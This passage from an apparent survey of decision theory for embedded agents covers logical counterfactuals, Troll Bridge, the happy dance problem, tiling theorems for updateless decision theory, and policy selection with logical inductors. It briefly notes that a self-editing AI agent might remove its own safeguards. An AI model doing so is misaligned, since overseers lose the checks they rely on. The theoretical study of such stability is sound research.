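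Soares and Fallenstein explain that to draw the graph, the agent would have to recognise its own algorithm in other physical systems, even if it were written in a foreign programming language or deliberately disguised. Finding exact copies wouldn't be enough, because an opponent that copies the agent 80% of the time and does the opposite otherwise should depend partly on the agent's algorithm and partly on chance. The agent would also need a rule for how changing one algorithm's output affects others, such as algorithms that never refer to the agent but still correlate with it.

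Barnett's theory showed that a policy-based agent doesn't always need these logical arrows. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023), which treats FDT as CDT applied to decision rules and logical causes, reaches nearly the same conclusion about when they are needed. Physical causation is enough for an updateless CDT agent to leave the $1,000 in Newcomb's problem, but logical causation matters in the twin prisoner's dilemma.

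### Conditioning on actions the agent never takes

If an agent stays a little uncertain about what it will do, it can evaluate each action by conditioning on it, as EDT does, but the answer may not be sensible. Demski and Garrabrant imagine an agent that almost always takes the left path and would go right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits. Conditioning on going right means conditioning on being damaged, so going right looks terrible even if it is the better path.

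Logical inductors seemed promising here because they assign probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or refuted, including statements about what a program will output. A logical inductor works like a market in which traders bet on such statements, and the prices are its probabilities. In *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* (2017), Garrabrant showed that an agent relying on one can still take the $5 forever. The first obstacle he describes is that the agent cannot observe the results of actions it does not take.

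Suppose one trader starts out with most of the market's money. It places bets that apply only if the agent takes the $10, and these push down the expected payoff of doing so. It also bets, correctly, on what the $5 will pay. The agent compares the two and takes the $5. The market cancels the bets about the $10 because their condition never came true, and the trader loses nothing and does the same next time. (One reader asked whether a rule could keep the probability of every action above some minimum. It couldn't, because only actually taking the $10 would cost the trader money.)

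This example only illustrates the obstacle, since a logical inductor that respected known proofs would get the five-and-ten problem right. The obstacle matters when the agent can't prove what its actions lead to and has to generalise from experience.

The standard remedy is exploration, in which the agent takes each action at random a small fraction of the time, at moments it can't predict. The agent then learns what it gets from taking the $10 and usually takes it. But random actions can be disastrous, and they can have different consequences from the same actions taken on purpose. In Demski and Garrabrant's example, an agent applies for a job as a security guard, and the interviewer can read its source code. A random theft might benefit the agent, because the interviewer couldn't have foreseen it, but the agent wouldn't be hired if it were the kind of agent that steals.

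Garrabrant gives a version of Newcomb's problem where this matters. The agent gets a small reward for taking the 10 and a much larger one if a predictor expects it to take the 5. The predictor knows exactly what the agent knows, so it can't tell when the agent will explore, and its prediction doesn't depend on the random choice. In the agent's experience, the 10 always pays a bit more. It learns to take the 10 nearly every time, the predictor comes to expect this, and the agent loses the large reward. Similarly, an exploring agent in a prisoner's dilemma with an imitator learns to defect.

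### Troll Bridge

The chicken rule and exploration stop an agent from being sure of its own action. *Troll Bridge*, a LessWrong post on results by Sam Eisenstat, shows that this protection can lead to a bad argument. In the post's puzzle, an agent wants to cross a bridge, and a troll will blow up the bridge if the agent crosses "for a dumb reason", such as unsound logic.

In the purely logical version, crossing safely is worth 10, being blown up is worth −10 and staying away is worth 0. The troll blows up the bridge if the agent crosses and PA is inconsistent. The agent looks for proofs of what each action is worth and takes the action with the highest proven value. Let Q be the sentence "if the agent crosses, it gets −10".

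1. Suppose PA proves Q, and suppose the agent crosses anyway.
2. The agent must then have proved a better value for crossing, either 10 or 0. PA has proved two different values for something the agent actually does, so PA is inconsistent.
3. The troll therefore blows up the bridge, and the agent gets −10.
4. So if PA proves Q, Q is true. PA can prove this too, and by Löb's theorem it proves Q.

The agent finds this proof and doesn't cross. That is reasonable for an agent that acts only on proofs, because it can't prove that PA is consistent. But it is oddly certain that the bridge would have exploded, as if crossing could make arithmetic inconsistent.

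In the probabilistic version, the agent makes a clear mistake. It follows a chicken rule, which makes it cross if it ever gives crossing a probability of zero, and the troll blows up the bridge only if the agent crosses because of that rule. The agent should weigh a small risk of explosion against a likely gain of 10, but a similar proof makes it certain that the bridge will explode if it crosses. It would stay away even if the penalty for an explosion were only 0.000001.

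Exploration doesn't solve the problem either, because the troll can treat a random crossing as another dumb reason. An agent that explores and uses a logical inductor might cross safely for a long time, earning 10 on each trip, until it finds the proof and stops. A simple learner that doesn't reason about proofs can do better, because it keeps crossing if it starts out expecting the bridge to be safe.

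One reader thought the agent's reasoning was sane, since an agent that has proved itself consistent must be inconsistent. The reply was that a chess player has to work out what a move leads to before calling it insane. Otherwise the player could avoid a good move merely because making it would seem like a sign of madness. The post's author agrees that such trolls are a low-priority worry. The puzzle is meant to test definitions of counterfactuals.

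Troll Bridge is a hard test because agents need something like the chicken rule to block spurious proofs, and the chicken rule lets the troll's argument through. Measuring the length of proofs doesn't help. Garrabrant conjectured, roughly, that a false statement counterfactually implies whatever follows from it by an unusually short proof. *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* gives a counterexample with a similar choice, in which one action yields 10 if PA is consistent and 0 if it isn't, and the other yields 5.

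### The happy dance problem

All these failures involve an agent reasoning about logic or its own code. Demski's *The Happy Dance Problem*, based mainly on Garrabrant's ideas, shows that supposing a policy can go wrong even when the only uncertainty is about ordinary facts. An agent may receive some money, and if it does, it can do a happy dance. It finds the dance embarrassing, so the money is worth $1,000 without the dance and $900 with it. The agent's prior assigns probability 0.5 to no money, 0.4 to money and a dance, and 0.1 to money and no dance. Dancing doesn't affect whether the money arrives, so the agent should plan not to dance.

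An updateless agent has to condition on a policy such as "if I see the money, I dance". Read as an ordinary "if" statement, this only rules out the case where the money arrives and the agent doesn't dance. The remaining cases are no money, with probability 0.5, and money with a dance, with probability 0.4. These rescale to 0.556 and 0.444, so the policy seems to be worth $400. The policy of not dancing instead rules out the case where the money arrives and the agent dances. The probability of no money is then 0.833 and that of money without a dance is 0.167, so this policy seems to be worth about $167. The agent plans to dance because refusing makes the money look less likely.

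Another method leaves the chance of money at 0.5 and resets only the chance of dancing given that the money arrives. Dancing is then worth $450 and not dancing $500, which is correct. But in transparent Newcomb, this method leaves the chance of a full box unchanged whatever the agent plans to do if it sees one, so the agent takes both boxes. The original probabilities don't contain enough information to tell the two problems apart.

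The repair is to treat the whole policy as one variable, so that "the agent's code would dance on seeing money" is true or false even in worlds where the money never arrives. In the happy dance problem, this variable is unrelated to the money, so the policies are worth $450 and $500. In transparent Newcomb, it is correlated with the full box because the predictor examined the policy. The UDT 1.1 formula already has such a variable, since it conditions on the agent's policy being π.

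Demski admits that this leaves open where the agent gets its beliefs about the correlation. The repair is enough in a game, where the stated rules supply those beliefs. Demski also concedes that the example is flawed, because an updateless agent wouldn't dance and so shouldn't expect to. But correcting the prior may not help, because an agent that was almost certain it would dance could use the faulty method, conclude that it would get no money if it refused, and dance as expected.

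### Doing without logical counterfactuals

Some proposals try to remove the impossible supposition. Kocurek's *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents* develops a point close to Schwarz's. If "my decision algorithm" means whichever algorithm the agent happens to use, rather than one particular function, the agent is only supposing that it uses a different algorithm. Kocurek, who favours CDT, argues that this reading gives FDT's usual verdicts and suits people better, since they seldom know their own algorithm.

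An agent must again suppose something impossible if it is certain which function it runs and would stay certain while imagining a different output. An artificial agent that can read its own source code might be in this position. Kocurek thinks even this case is solvable, perhaps by treating the supposition as a change in what the agent's words mean, but he leaves open how to choose among the many possible changes of meaning.

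A related proposal is policy-dependent source code. Suppose a robot learns that its code is A, and that A goes left. Under this proposal, if the robot had gone right, it would have had different code and would have seen that code instead. This avoids contradiction, and it fits UDT because the code depends on the robot's whole policy. However, it also makes what the robot sees now depend on what it would do later. The imagined world may also differ from the real one in irrelevant ways. Suppose the robot has learned over many rounds that going left gives a reward of 10 and going right gives 5. A robot that would still go right after that experience might come from a very different world, perhaps one where the reward for going right is 100, which is a bad reason for the real robot to go right. The proposal's originator has since lost some confidence in it.

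*Deconfusing Logical Counterfactuals* suggests that the agent should erase some of its knowledge until what remains is consistent with more than one action. The agent then never has to assume that a function returns *b* when it really returns *a*, but the difficulty becomes deciding what to erase.

Counterfactual nonrealism goes further and denies that there is any fact about what would have happened. An agent is unsure what it will do until it acts, and it can use ordinary "if" statements about each action. Proof search is based on the same idea, so nonrealism has the same trouble with spurious proofs. Nonrealism also suits agents that update on what they have seen, which refuse to pay Omega once the coin has landed heads. Giving up logical counterfactuals in this way could mean giving up mixed-upside updatelessness too.

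Demski's *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* (2021) treats counterfactuals as subjective, much as many people treat probabilities. On this view, counterfactuals should obey a few rules of coherence, but there is no correct procedure for finding them. An agent at the troll's bridge could then prove that crossing leads to an explosion and still give crossing a high counterfactual value, which blocks the argument. These rules permit many different counterfactuals, and an agent can't work out from coherence alone whether a given predictor is responding to its policy.

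Other researchers want agents to learn from experience which choices earn high rewards. One aim of *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (2023) is to do away with counterfactuals. Its agents keep testing strategies that promise high rewards and follow the ones that produce them. They learn to leave the $1,000 in Newcomb's problem and mostly choose as EDT recommends, but the theory guarantees reasonable behaviour only in the long run. It also doesn't explain why an agent should pay Omega in a game it will never play again.

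The most recent work still avoids the problem and does not supply a general definition of a logical counterfactual. Demski and colleagues' 2025 work on tiling uses expected utility instead of proofs, partly because Löb's theorem causes trouble for agents that must prove things about themselves. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) models agents that are part of their environment and predict their own actions as well as everything else. These agents choose by conditioning on their own actions, and the paper mentions FDT and a policy-based form of EDT as alternatives. Demski's 2026 definitions make a decision problem a function of the agent's procedure, so the dependence is part of the problem itself.

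A 2023 survey, *some summaries of agent foundations work*, concludes that UDT, FDT and proof-based theories explain little about how a real agent could learn what logically depends on its decision. The later proposals haven't solved this problem.

### Which problems need one?

The gap matters more in some problems than in others. In the table below, a "stated link" is a rule that gives the outcome, or its probability, for each policy. Two of the problems haven't been introduced yet. In the absent-minded driver problem, a driver can't tell which of two junctions he has reached. In agent simulates predictor, the agent has enough computing power to work out the prediction before it chooses.

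| Problem | Link from policy to outcome | Is a logical counterfactual needed? |
|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual mugging, with a coin | Omega pays on tails if the policy is to pay on heads | No, the stated link is enough |
| Transparent Newcomb | The predictor fills the large box according to what the policy does on seeing it full | No, the stated link is enough, and it can be an ordinary causal one |
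| Absent-minded driver | One policy governs the choice at both junctions | No, the stated link is enough |
| Twin prisoner's dilemma | One policy produces both players' choices | Not if the rules state this link. An agent that has to work it out from matching code needs a logical counterfactual or evidential reasoning |
| Agent simulates predictor | The prediction depends on the policy, though the agent can calculate it | A stated link ranks the policies, but an agent that has calculated the prediction needs one to suppose that the result was different |

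## Evidence from theorems: does an updateless agent want to stay updateless?

An agent that can rewrite its own code can stop being updateless. If it would choose to, updatelessness fails by its own standard, which is to do what one would have wanted to commit to. Demski and colleagues study whether agents would make such changes to themselves, under the name "tiling". A set of properties tiles if an agent that has them has no motive to change them, so they repeat over time like tiles across a floor. An earlier stage of the agent trusts a later stage if it wouldn't modify that stage given the chance. Whether the earlier stage trusts the later one can depend on which modifications are available.

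Tiling matters for artificial agents because an agent that can edit itself might remove its own safeguards. It is also a test of rationality, since a decision theory that recommends switching to another, as CDT does, is in some sense inconsistent.

Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff began this work in 2013 with agents that reason by proof, but Löb's theorem was an obstacle. Stuart Armstrong then pointed out that the theorem doesn't apply to probabilistic reasoning. Demski and colleagues build on his observation, and they describe their proofs as mathematical sketches. As far as they know, theirs are the first published tiling theorems for UDT.

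### Self-modification as a change of policy

In this setting, a policy-point is an observation paired with the action the agent takes after it. A policy is a set of policy-points, one for each observation, and the agent's memories count as part of what it observes. An action is self-modifying if it forces the policy to contain particular policy-points. Each self-modifying action has a counterpart that looks the same from outside but doesn't modify the agent. For example, if a robot can rewire itself with a soldering iron, the counterpart is pretending to do so.

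Suppose the robot makes one choice in the morning and another in the evening. In the morning it can rest, rewire itself to go left in the evening, or pretend to rewire itself. In the evening it can go left or right. Under the policy "rewire, then go right", the robot goes left, because the rewiring overrides the second part of the policy. To an onlooker, this looks the same as pretending to rewire and then going left, so the robot's effective policy is "pretend, then go left". In general, one finds the effective policy by replacing each self-modifying action with its pretend version and writing the forced responses into the policy, until no self-modification remains.

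This treatment leaves a lot out. It assumes that a modification always works and can't depend on what the policy was before. It also excludes modifications that loop or race each other, because the policy would then have no single effective version.

### The theorem for UDT 1.1

A world could simply punish agents for keeping their decision theory, so any tiling theorem has to exclude some worlds. Demski and colleagues exclude unfair ones. It is fair to punish an agent for walking east, since it can walk another way, but unfair to punish it for being written in C++. Their first fairness condition, Policy Fairness, makes a policy's expected utility depend only on its effective version:

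$$\operatorname{eff}(\pi_1) = \operatorname{eff}(\pi_2) \;\Rightarrow\; \mathbb{E}_p(u \mid \pi^* = \pi_1) = \mathbb{E}_p(u \mid \pi^* = \pi_2)$$

The proof for UDT 1.1 is then very short. Take any policy that includes self-modification. Its effective policy includes none and has the same expected utility. So no self-modifying policy can beat every policy without self-modification, and an agent that picks the best policy never strictly prefers to modify itself. The robot gains nothing by rewiring itself to go left when it could just plan to go left. (The two options are tied, so the theorem doesn't stop an agent from rewiring itself for no reason.)

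The result depends on the agent using the same prior throughout. An agent that will update has a reason to rewire itself or sign a contract before the coin toss in counterfactual mugging, but an updateless agent needs to do neither.

Demski and colleagues are not satisfied with this theorem, because UDT 1.1 chooses its whole policy in one calculation and so never has to trust a decision it will make later. A powerful agent couldn't realistically work that way, since it would have to do some new thinking in new situations. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff had already proposed the Vingean Principle, which requires a tiling result to allow for an agent that can't predict what its successor will do. The agent has to base its trust on general facts about how the successor decides.

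### Two theorems for UDT 1.0

UDT 1.0 suits this principle better, because it chooses each response while unsure about the others. But it can get stuck, as it did in the two-button game, and that possibility would give it a reason to turn itself into UDT 1.1. The second theorem excludes such cases with an assumption called Policy Coordination. Under this assumption, if some policy is at least as good overall as the agent's actual policy, then each of that policy's actions, judged separately, must look at least as good as the action the agent actually takes.

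The two-button game violates this assumption when the agent is stuck on red, because pressing green twice is the better policy but each green press on its own looks worse than a red one.

Suppose Policy Fairness and Policy Coordination hold, but the agent strictly prefers some self-modifying action. Its effective policy is just as good as its actual one, so by Policy Coordination each action in the effective policy must look at least as good as the action it replaces. None of those actions is self-modifying, which contradicts the strict preference. Demski and colleagues object to their own proof because the agent trusts itself only because of a "bold and unjustifiable assumption" that its decisions are good.

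The third theorem makes the agent reason about how it decides. It has five assumptions:

- Limited Self-Modification: each self-modifying action changes one response, to some other observation, and can't force a further self-modification.
- Fine-Grained Fairness: a self-modifying action is worth the same as pretending to modify oneself, supposing that one's policy already contained the forced response.
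- Faith in Joint Argmax: the agent considers the best pair of responses to two observations. If it supposes only that its second response is "whichever one belongs to the best pair", it must expect to do at least as well as if it knew which one that was.
- Action Coordination: the agent is certain that the response that looks best on its own also belongs to the best pair.
- Knowledge of Decision Procedure: the agent is certain that it follows UDT 1.0, though it needn't know which actions UDT 1.0 will select.

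Applied to the robot, the proof runs as follows:

1. By Fine-Grained Fairness, rewiring is worth what pretending would be worth if the robot were already going to go left in the evening.
2. That is no more than the value of the best morning action without rewiring, given that the robot goes left in the evening.
3. This in turn is no more than the value of the best pair of morning and evening actions.
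4. By Faith in Joint Argmax, the robot expects at least as much from the best morning action if it supposes that its evening action will be whichever one belongs to the best pair.
5. By Action Coordination, that is the evening action UDT 1.0 would choose on its own.
6. By Knowledge of Decision Procedure, the robot is already certain that it will take that action, so the supposition adds nothing. Rewiring is therefore worth no more than the best morning action without it.

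This proof respects, or nearly respects, the Vingean Principle. The robot doesn't know what it will do in the evening, but Faith in Joint Argmax requires it to know or overestimate how good that action will be. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good one's next chess move will be before finding the move. The proof also puts expectations inside other expectations, so the agent needs probabilities about its own probabilities. A framework for such probabilities exists, but no real computer could run it.

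Action Coordination is milder than the condition in an earlier version of the theorem, which required that learning one response would never change which other response was best. The earlier condition fails in the two-button game whatever the prior, because the agent should always match its other press. Action Coordination holds in that game if the agent thinks its other press is less than two-thirds likely to be red, but it still excludes the game when the prior leans more heavily towards red.

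Limited Self-Modification is the most obviously unrealistic assumption. Demski and colleagues think they could relax it a good deal, though perhaps not completely. An agent can't learn from experience whether a permanent change to itself was a good idea, because it will never have seen all the consequences.

### Does conditioning avoid logical counterfactuals?

These proofs use ordinary conditional expectations, such as the expected utility given "I go left in the evening", and not logical counterfactuals. In these formulas, π* is the agent's symbol for its own policy. While the agent doesn't know its policy, the supposition that it goes left is neither a contradiction nor a tautology, so the agent can condition on it as on any other uncertain fact.

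This avoids the problem in a game with stated rules, because the rules determine what each policy is worth and anyone can check whether they satisfy Policy Fairness. The rules of counterfactual mugging satisfy it if Omega cares only whether the agent would pay on heads, and not whether a calculation or a rewired circuit would make it pay. The theorem for UDT 1.1 then applies without any account of impossible suppositions.

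An agent that has to supply the conditional expectations itself must stay unsure of its own action, yet the third theorem assumes that it is certain of its decision procedure. If it could also work out every consequence of its beliefs, it would know its action, and conditioning on any other action would be undefined. Demski's *Coherent Care* (2026) has the same problem. If an agent's beliefs have to match what happens, it must give probability zero to the actions it won't take, and EDT can't evaluate those actions. Demski thinks there are several ways to fix this but doesn't commit to one.

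The theorems also don't require the conditional expectations to be sensible. The agent that thinks it would go right only if a cosmic ray had damaged its circuits can satisfy Policy Fairness, provided it expects equally bad results from rewiring itself to go right. It will then keep going left and won't want to change, even if the right-hand path is better. So a tiling theorem can show that an agent is stable even when the agent is badly mistaken. The proofs can do without a definition of logical counterfactuals only because they let the prior contain almost any beliefs about what would follow from each action. A theory of logical counterfactuals was meant to explain where those beliefs should come from.

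### Replacing omniscience with learning

*Tiling Without Omniscience*, a 2026 note, tries to make the third theorem more realistic. In that theorem, the agent must know the value of its future choice without knowing the choice, which the note treats as a form of logical omniscience. The note first lets the agent be wrong about that value by up to some amount ε. This error enters the proof at only one step and no later step enlarges it, so no self-modification can look better than the best alternative by more than ε.

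The note then has the agent make the same kind of decision over many rounds, using the learning method from *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*. The agent's average shortfall from the best pair of responses tends to zero. Its errors about which response is best also vanish on average, if its probabilities match observed frequencies and its estimates track the rewards it gets. The agent has to meet these standards only for statements it uses to compare actions. It doesn't need beliefs about its own beliefs, because it acts directly on its current estimates.

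The one remaining condition about the world is what the note calls the independence of branch probabilities. It requires that the agent's response to one observation give no evidence about its response to another. In the note's example, one action yields 0.9 if the agent responds well to the other observation and 0.2 if it responds badly, while a second action yields 0.8 or 0.1. The first action is better in either case. But if taking the first action is evidence that the agent will respond badly to the other observation, and taking the second is evidence that it will respond well, the first is worth 0.2 and the second 0.8. Newcomb's problem has the same structure, so the condition excludes a kind of case that updateless theories were designed to handle.

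The theorem that uses this condition makes two other strong assumptions. One response must be the best regardless of what the agent would do in the other situation, and the response with the highest true value must not be self-modifying. The second assumption is very close to what a tiling theorem is supposed to prove, so the theorem mainly shows that the agent's estimates will come to reflect what was assumed.

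One of the two ways to drop the independence condition is to consider only situations in which the agent's actual response is best whatever it does elsewhere. The agent then never has to ask what its other response would be if it took an action it doesn't take, which according to the note is a counterfactual about an event of probability zero. However, the agent may settle for less than the best policy available. This version also still assumes that the best response isn't self-modifying.

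The other way is for the agent to commit to exploring, trying every pair of responses infinitely often but less and less frequently. It then learns directly what each pair is worth and doesn't need either of the strong assumptions. It can test a modification by pretending to make it and then giving the response that the modification would have forced.

However, exploration works here only because each pair's average reward stays the same. In Garrabrant's version of Newcomb's problem, the reward for taking the 10 changes once the predictor learns to expect that choice, so the result doesn't apply. An agent that makes only one decision can't explore.

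Every version in the note keeps Limited Self-Modification, and the agent and its successor share one set of estimates. The proof would have to be different if the successor formed its own estimates. Borrowing from Demski's 2025 paper *Communication & Trust*, the note suggests that the agent could tell its successor which comparisons matter and how accurate to be about them. *Communication & Trust Writing Notes* (Demski, 2025) traces that paper to Garrabrant's suggestion that communication between instances of UDT could improve the theorems.

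### Would the agent choose a different successor?

Finnveden's *When does EDT seek evidence about correlations?* gives a case in which an EDT agent would not want an updateless successor. Alice and Bob each choose a successor, either an updateless EDT agent or a program that always defects. The two successors then play a prisoner's dilemma in which each can pay $1 to send the other side $10. On both Alice's and Bob's priors, two updateless successors would almost certainly act alike. Alice thinks there is a 50% chance that Bob will choose an updateless one, and that her own choice is no evidence about his choice or about what any successor will do. Nobody can see or predict the other side's choice.

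An updateless successor would cooperate, because it values cooperating at −$1 + ½ × $10 = $4 and defecting at about nothing, since Bob's updateless successor would then defect too. Alice, however, expects $5 from Bob's side whichever successor she picks. An updateless one would spend $1 of it, so she picks the one that defects. If Bob reasons the same way, they both get nothing, whereas two updateless successors would have earned $9 each.

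Finnveden concludes that an EDT agent wants its successor to help those whose choices were correlated with the agent's own, not those whose choices are correlated with the successor's. This conclusion depends on the no-prediction assumption, because an updateless successor would be much better if each side could see what the other had deployed.

The case is also a problem for agents that are already updateless, since Alice observes nothing before she chooses and so has nothing to update on. A commenter on LessWrong extended the case this way in reply to Demski. A later decision may have correlations that an earlier one lacks, and the agent at the earlier stage has no reason to let its later self act on them.

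Demski answered that tiling always depends on assumptions, and that the relevant one here, which would exclude the counterexample, is that a decision has the same correlations as an earlier self-modification that forces it. He called this a big assumption but one he would expect UDT to need, because outcomes in a fair world depend on an agent's policy and not on how the agent arrived at it.

Fine-Grained Fairness makes essentially this assumption, and Alice's case violates it. Choosing the defector amounts to a self-modification that forces a later defection, and Alice values it at $5. Fairness requires her to assign the same value to keeping the updateless successor and supposing that it defects. But if it defected, Bob's updateless successor would almost certainly defect too, and Alice would get about $0. The theorem is still correct, but it doesn't apply when agents are linked only because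 they reason alike.

The commenter doubted that the assumption holds often enough to be useful. In the commenter's example, a person programs an AI to take some action, and a thousand years later a superintelligence descended from that AI decides whether to take it. The person's choice probably correlates with the choices of other humans and evolved species, while the superintelligence's choice probably correlates with those of other superintelligences. Demski replied that such theorems are sanity checks on easy cases. If UDT chose its successor sensibly when the assumption failed, he would count that as a success even if the successor didn't use UDT. He also thought it plausible that UDT needs generalising.

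*UDT1.01* is a proposed revision of UDT meant to handle the difference between early and late decisions. *UDT1.01 Essential Miscellanea* starts with the argument that deciding later is better because a later choice can take more into account. Before learning anything new, an agent should expect the action that looks best later to be at least as good as the one that looks best now. Under some assumptions, logical inductors come to expect that waiting is better.

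The most doubtful of these assumptions is that committing to an action now is worth no more than the value the agent expects its later self to assign to that action. This fails against an opponent who can see early commitments but isn't clever enough to respond to what the later self will do. It also fails for Alice, because committing to defect now is worth $5 to her, while an updateless successor would value defecting at about $0. UDT1.01 therefore adds a term for the effects that only early commitments have, which the later self would otherwise ignore.

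## Updatelessness about logical facts as a separate problem

When the trillionth digit of pi replaces Omega's coin, a policy of paying is still worth $450 to an agent that hasn't calculated the digit. But the agent could calculate the digit before Omega arrived, whereas it couldn't work out the result of a coin toss it knows nothing about just by thinking. If the digit is odd, Omega has to ask what the agent would have done had the digit been even to decide whether the agent gets the $1,000, and there is no consistent world in which the digit is even.

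### What is the other branch?

Omega could tell a simulated copy of the agent that the digit is even and see whether the copy pays. This version of the game is well defined because a program has a definite response to any input, true or false. But if the copy calculates the digit itself, it finds that the digit is odd, and a commenter on the LessWrong post *Should logical probabilities be updateless too* concluded that the game is then undefined.

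Omega could also edit the copy's code so that the calculation returns "even". This is easy if a single labelled subroutine computes the digit. But an agent might compute it by several methods, some of them encrypted, and compare the results. Omega's edits would miss some of these methods. Two agents with the same policy could then get different rewards because one does its arithmetic more obscurely. Policy Fairness, the condition in the tiling theorem for UDT 1.1, rules out problems like this.

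In another version of the game, Omega doesn't have to imagine an impossible digit, because it makes its prediction before anyone can calculate the digit. On Monday, nobody has enough computing power to learn anything about the digit, and Omega estimates the probability that the agent will hand over $1 on Tuesday if the digit turns out to be even. On Tuesday, everybody can calculate the digit. If it is even, Omega asks for the $1. If it is odd, Omega pays the agent $10 with the probability it estimated. By Monday's beliefs, a policy of paying is worth ½ × $10 − ½ × $1 = $4.50. So the logical mugging can make sense, at least when the predictor doesn't yet know the digit.

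It is still unclear how long the agent should keep paying. *Should logical probabilities be updateless too* starts from the principle that an agent should do whatever it would have committed to. If the agent was once willing to bet on the digit at even odds, it seemingly must keep paying even after the answer becomes as obvious to it as 2 + 2 = 4. Its designer would have to give it a permanent "logical prior", a set of probabilities for mathematical statements that no later proof could change. The post calls this conclusion startling and asks whether it can be avoided.

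One commenter replied that coin tosses and calculations give an agent different kinds of information. Seeing the coin tells the agent which of its possible worlds it is in, without changing its list of worlds. Calculating the digit can show that some worlds on the list were never possible. UDT was designed for agents with more than enough computing power, which only ever get the first kind of information, so it gives no guidance about the second. The commenter leaned towards not paying.

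If Omega tosses a coin to decide whether even or odd digits will cost the agent money, the ordinary argument for paying applies again, even if the arithmetic is easy, because the coin toss is a real chance event that the agent can be updateless about.

### Agent simulates predictor

An agent can also lose money by thinking too much in a version of Newcomb's problem that Gary Drescher proposed in 2010. The predictor relies on a general understanding of how the agent makes decisions, not a detailed simulation. The agent has far more computing power and can simulate the predictor exactly.

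The agent runs the simulation and learns what the predictor has done. It then gives that prediction a probability of 1 whether it supposes that it takes one box or two, so taking both looks $1,000 better. The predictor understands the agent well enough to foresee this and leaves the large box empty, so the agent gets $1,000. A less powerful agent that couldn't run the simulation might have got $1,000,000.

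*Agents that can predict their Newcomb predictor* (2015) works through two formal versions of Newcomb's problem, using PA and the stronger theory ZFC. ZFC can prove that whatever PA proves about numbers is true. The agent follows proof-based UDT, so it starts with the best payoff, $1,001,000, and works down.

In the first version, the predictor searches for proofs in PA, and the agent searches ZFC proofs up to a large fixed length. ZFC proves that the agent takes one box if and only if PA proves that it does. The agent can't prove that any action earns $1,001,000, but it can prove that taking one box earns $1,000,000, so it takes one box. PA proves this, and the box is full.

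The second version swaps the two systems, so the agent has more computing power and the predictor has stronger axioms. The predictor's search is finite, so PA can trace every step of it. If the box is full, the agent proves that taking both boxes earns $1,001,000, and takes both. If the box is empty, it proves that taking both earns $1,000, finds nothing better, and again takes both. ZFC has a short proof that the agent takes both boxes either way, and the predictor finds it and leaves the box empty. (One could defend the agent's choice on the grounds that PA can't prove the predictor's axioms consistent.)

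The agent would do better to choose a policy before looking at its simulation. If it first decides to take one box whatever the simulation shows, and the predictor can foresee this, the simulation is no more harmful than the see-through box in transparent Newcomb. This is all-upside updatelessness, since the agent gives up $1,000 and gets $1,000,000. But it requires the agent to be updateless about a computation, which doesn't follow from being updateless about observations.

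### Garrabrant's second obstacle

*Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* gives as its second obstacle that nobody knows how to make a logical-inductor agent updateless about computations. In Garrabrant's example, the agent knows whether a bit is 0 or 1, while the predictor considers the two equally likely. The agent can take 5 or 10. If the bit is 1, the agent also gets a large reward provided the predictor expects that it would take the 5 if the bit were 0. The predictor is otherwise powerful enough to foresee even the agent's random exploration, so the first obstacle, faulty beliefs about untaken actions, doesn't arise.

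Suppose the large reward is 100. Taking the 5 when the bit is 0 and the 10 when it is 1 has an expected value of ½ × 5 + ½ × 110 = 57.5, while always taking the 10 has an expected value of 10. The agent nevertheless learns to take the 10 nearly every time. When the bit is 0, the large reward isn't available, and 10 is more than 5. When the bit is 1, the reward depends on what the agent would have done if the bit had been 0, which it no longer controls.

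Garrabrant thinks such situations come up all the time. People who don't know a secret may still refuse to discuss the subject, even though refusing does them some social harm, so that their refusal gives nothing away when they do know one. He says poker is all about this. The way someone plays a weak hand affects what opponents can infer when the same player has a strong one.

A Bayesian agent could go back to its prior over the bit and choose a response to each value. A logical inductor has no prior of this sort, because its later beliefs come from further trading in its market, not from conditioning its earlier beliefs on what it has learned. Researchers tried to get such a prior from universal inductors, which are roughly logical inductors that aren't given any theorems. *A failed attempt at updatelessness using universal inductors* explains that this makes the agent unsure which logical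 theory it is in, when it needs to be unsure what particular computations will return.

More generally, the logical case is harder because an agent that is still learning mathematics has to give instructions to a later self that understands more than it does. In the usual examples of empirical updatelessness, the agent that chooses the policy is already as clever as it will ever be, and its later selves only have to look up their instructions. An agent that is still learning can't list a response to every theorem in advance. Even choosing a policy takes calculation, and the agent learns from the results. If it tries to plan for those results too, it has more situations to cover and needs still more calculation to choose a plan.

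### Letting an early stage choose the policy

Demski's *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* (2017) proposes a way to do without the missing prior. The agent runs a logical inductor for a short time and uses its beliefs at that point to choose a policy. It then runs the inductor for much longer and applies the policy to the later beliefs. In symbols, with *n* numbering both the decision problem and the late stage:

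$$\pi_n := \operatorname{argmax}_{\pi} \; \mathbb{E}_{f(n)}\big(U_n \mid \pi_n = \pi\big), \qquad A_n := \pi_n(P_n)$$

Here *f*(*n*) is the early stage, *U*ₙ is the utility in problem *n*, *P*ₙ is the inductor's late beliefs, and *A*ₙ is the action. Each policy is a program that takes the late beliefs and returns an action. The agent occasionally tries a random policy to learn how much utility each one yields.

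In the logical mugging, the agent comes to pay as long as the digit is too hard for the early stage to compute, because paying is the better policy under the early stage's beliefs. The method also handles the "agent simulates predictor" problem if the predictor has time to run the early stage. The predictor can then respond to the policy, so the early stage picks a policy of taking one box. If the predictor fills the box whenever it is at least 95% confident that the agent will take only that box, the agent can do so with a probability just over 95% and otherwise take both boxes, collecting the extra $1,000.

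The choice of *f* matters because the early stage has to run long enough to form sensible beliefs but stop before it learns whatever the agent should be updateless about. If *f* grows more slowly, the agent pays in muggings with digits that are easier to compute, but it takes longer to converge on reasonable policies and has to take crazier possibilities seriously. Demski gives no rule for finding the right point, and suspects there may not be one.

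Another of his examples shows how early the choice may have to be. A creator builds an agent and runs it only if its code shows that it will plant flowers. Planting flowers is somewhat bad for the agent, but not as bad as never existing. The early stage will choose to plant them only if it doesn't yet know that the agent exists. It could know this almost from the start if the designer gives it any sense data or axioms about itself.

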